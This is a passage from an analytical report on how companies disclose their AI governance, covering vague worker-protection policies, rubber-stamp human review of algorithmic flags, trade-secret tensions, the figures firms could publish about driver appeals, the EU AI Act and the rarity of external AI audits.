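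Vague promises are also difficult to enforce. Only 14 per cent of companies reported policies to limit AI's harm to workers, and many of those gave too little detail to show how the policies worked. The study contrasts a general commitment to protect employees from biased AI with a requirement to audit every screening tool for bias once a year. An employee can find out whether the company did the audit, but would struggle to prove that it broke the general commitment.

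Even if a policy is clear and has a named owner, output targets can lead reviewers to approve cases without checking them, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The same could happen to an inspector whose manager counts finished frames. There is no direct evidence that this pressure explains the gap at these five companies. But unlike the EU's Platform Work Directive, none of their published principles protects a reviewer who slows down work by disagreeing with the software.

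Some companies may do more than they publish, so weak disclosure accounts for an unknown part of the apparent gap between principles and practice. It cannot explain why Uber lost its case in Amsterdam. More likely, Uber kept poor records of its reviews, unless the reviews themselves were poor.

### Why don't companies publish more?

Continental's commitment to confidentiality can conflict with its commitment to explain AI decisions. In its code, the company asks AI Owners to keep the trade secrets in its AI "in strict confidence", and says these can include algorithms, training data and even the AI's outputs. It also promises to try to explain to users, where appropriate, why an AI made a decision. The code gives AI Owners little guidance on which commitment comes first.

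Companies can reasonably keep an exact fraud threshold secret to protect trade secrets and prevent fraud, concerns Uber also raised in Amsterdam. Those concerns do not apply to totals, such as how many cases people reviewed and how many decisions they changed.

Companies may also withhold such figures for reasons they are less likely to give. The first carmaker to publish how many bad welds its software misses might look worse than competitors that publish nothing. A platform whose reviewers almost never reject a flag might worry that drivers would use the rejection rate in court.

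Suppose a platform's software flags 10,000 drivers in a year. Reviewers clear 2,000 and restrict the accounts of the other 8,000. Of those 8,000 drivers, 1,500 appeal and 600 succeed. The platform could publish these five numbers without helping dishonest drivers avoid detection, and honest drivers would learn that 40 per cent of appeals succeed.

The figures would also show that at least 7.5 per cent of the 8,000 restrictions were wrong. The true share could be as high as 40 per cent if drivers who did not appeal were wrongly restricted as often as those who did. It is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The platform could estimate the true share by having someone re-examine 200 randomly chosen cases in which the driver did not appeal.

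Companies may disclose more if the law makes them. Among companies that reported following a governance framework, 53 per cent named the EU AI Act, although nearly half of those companies operate outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as a sign that binding rules work better than voluntary ones. The argument is plausible, but naming a law shows little commitment from a company that has to obey it anyway. The Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems also do not yet apply, so a company can name the Act without having to meet them.

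Readers would also need a reason to trust any figures a company published about itself. Outside auditors check financial accounts, but outside checks of AI seem to be rare. Only 9 per cent of the 2,972 companies in the study reported controls against bias, and just 2 per cent of those, or about five companies, mentioned a third-party audit.
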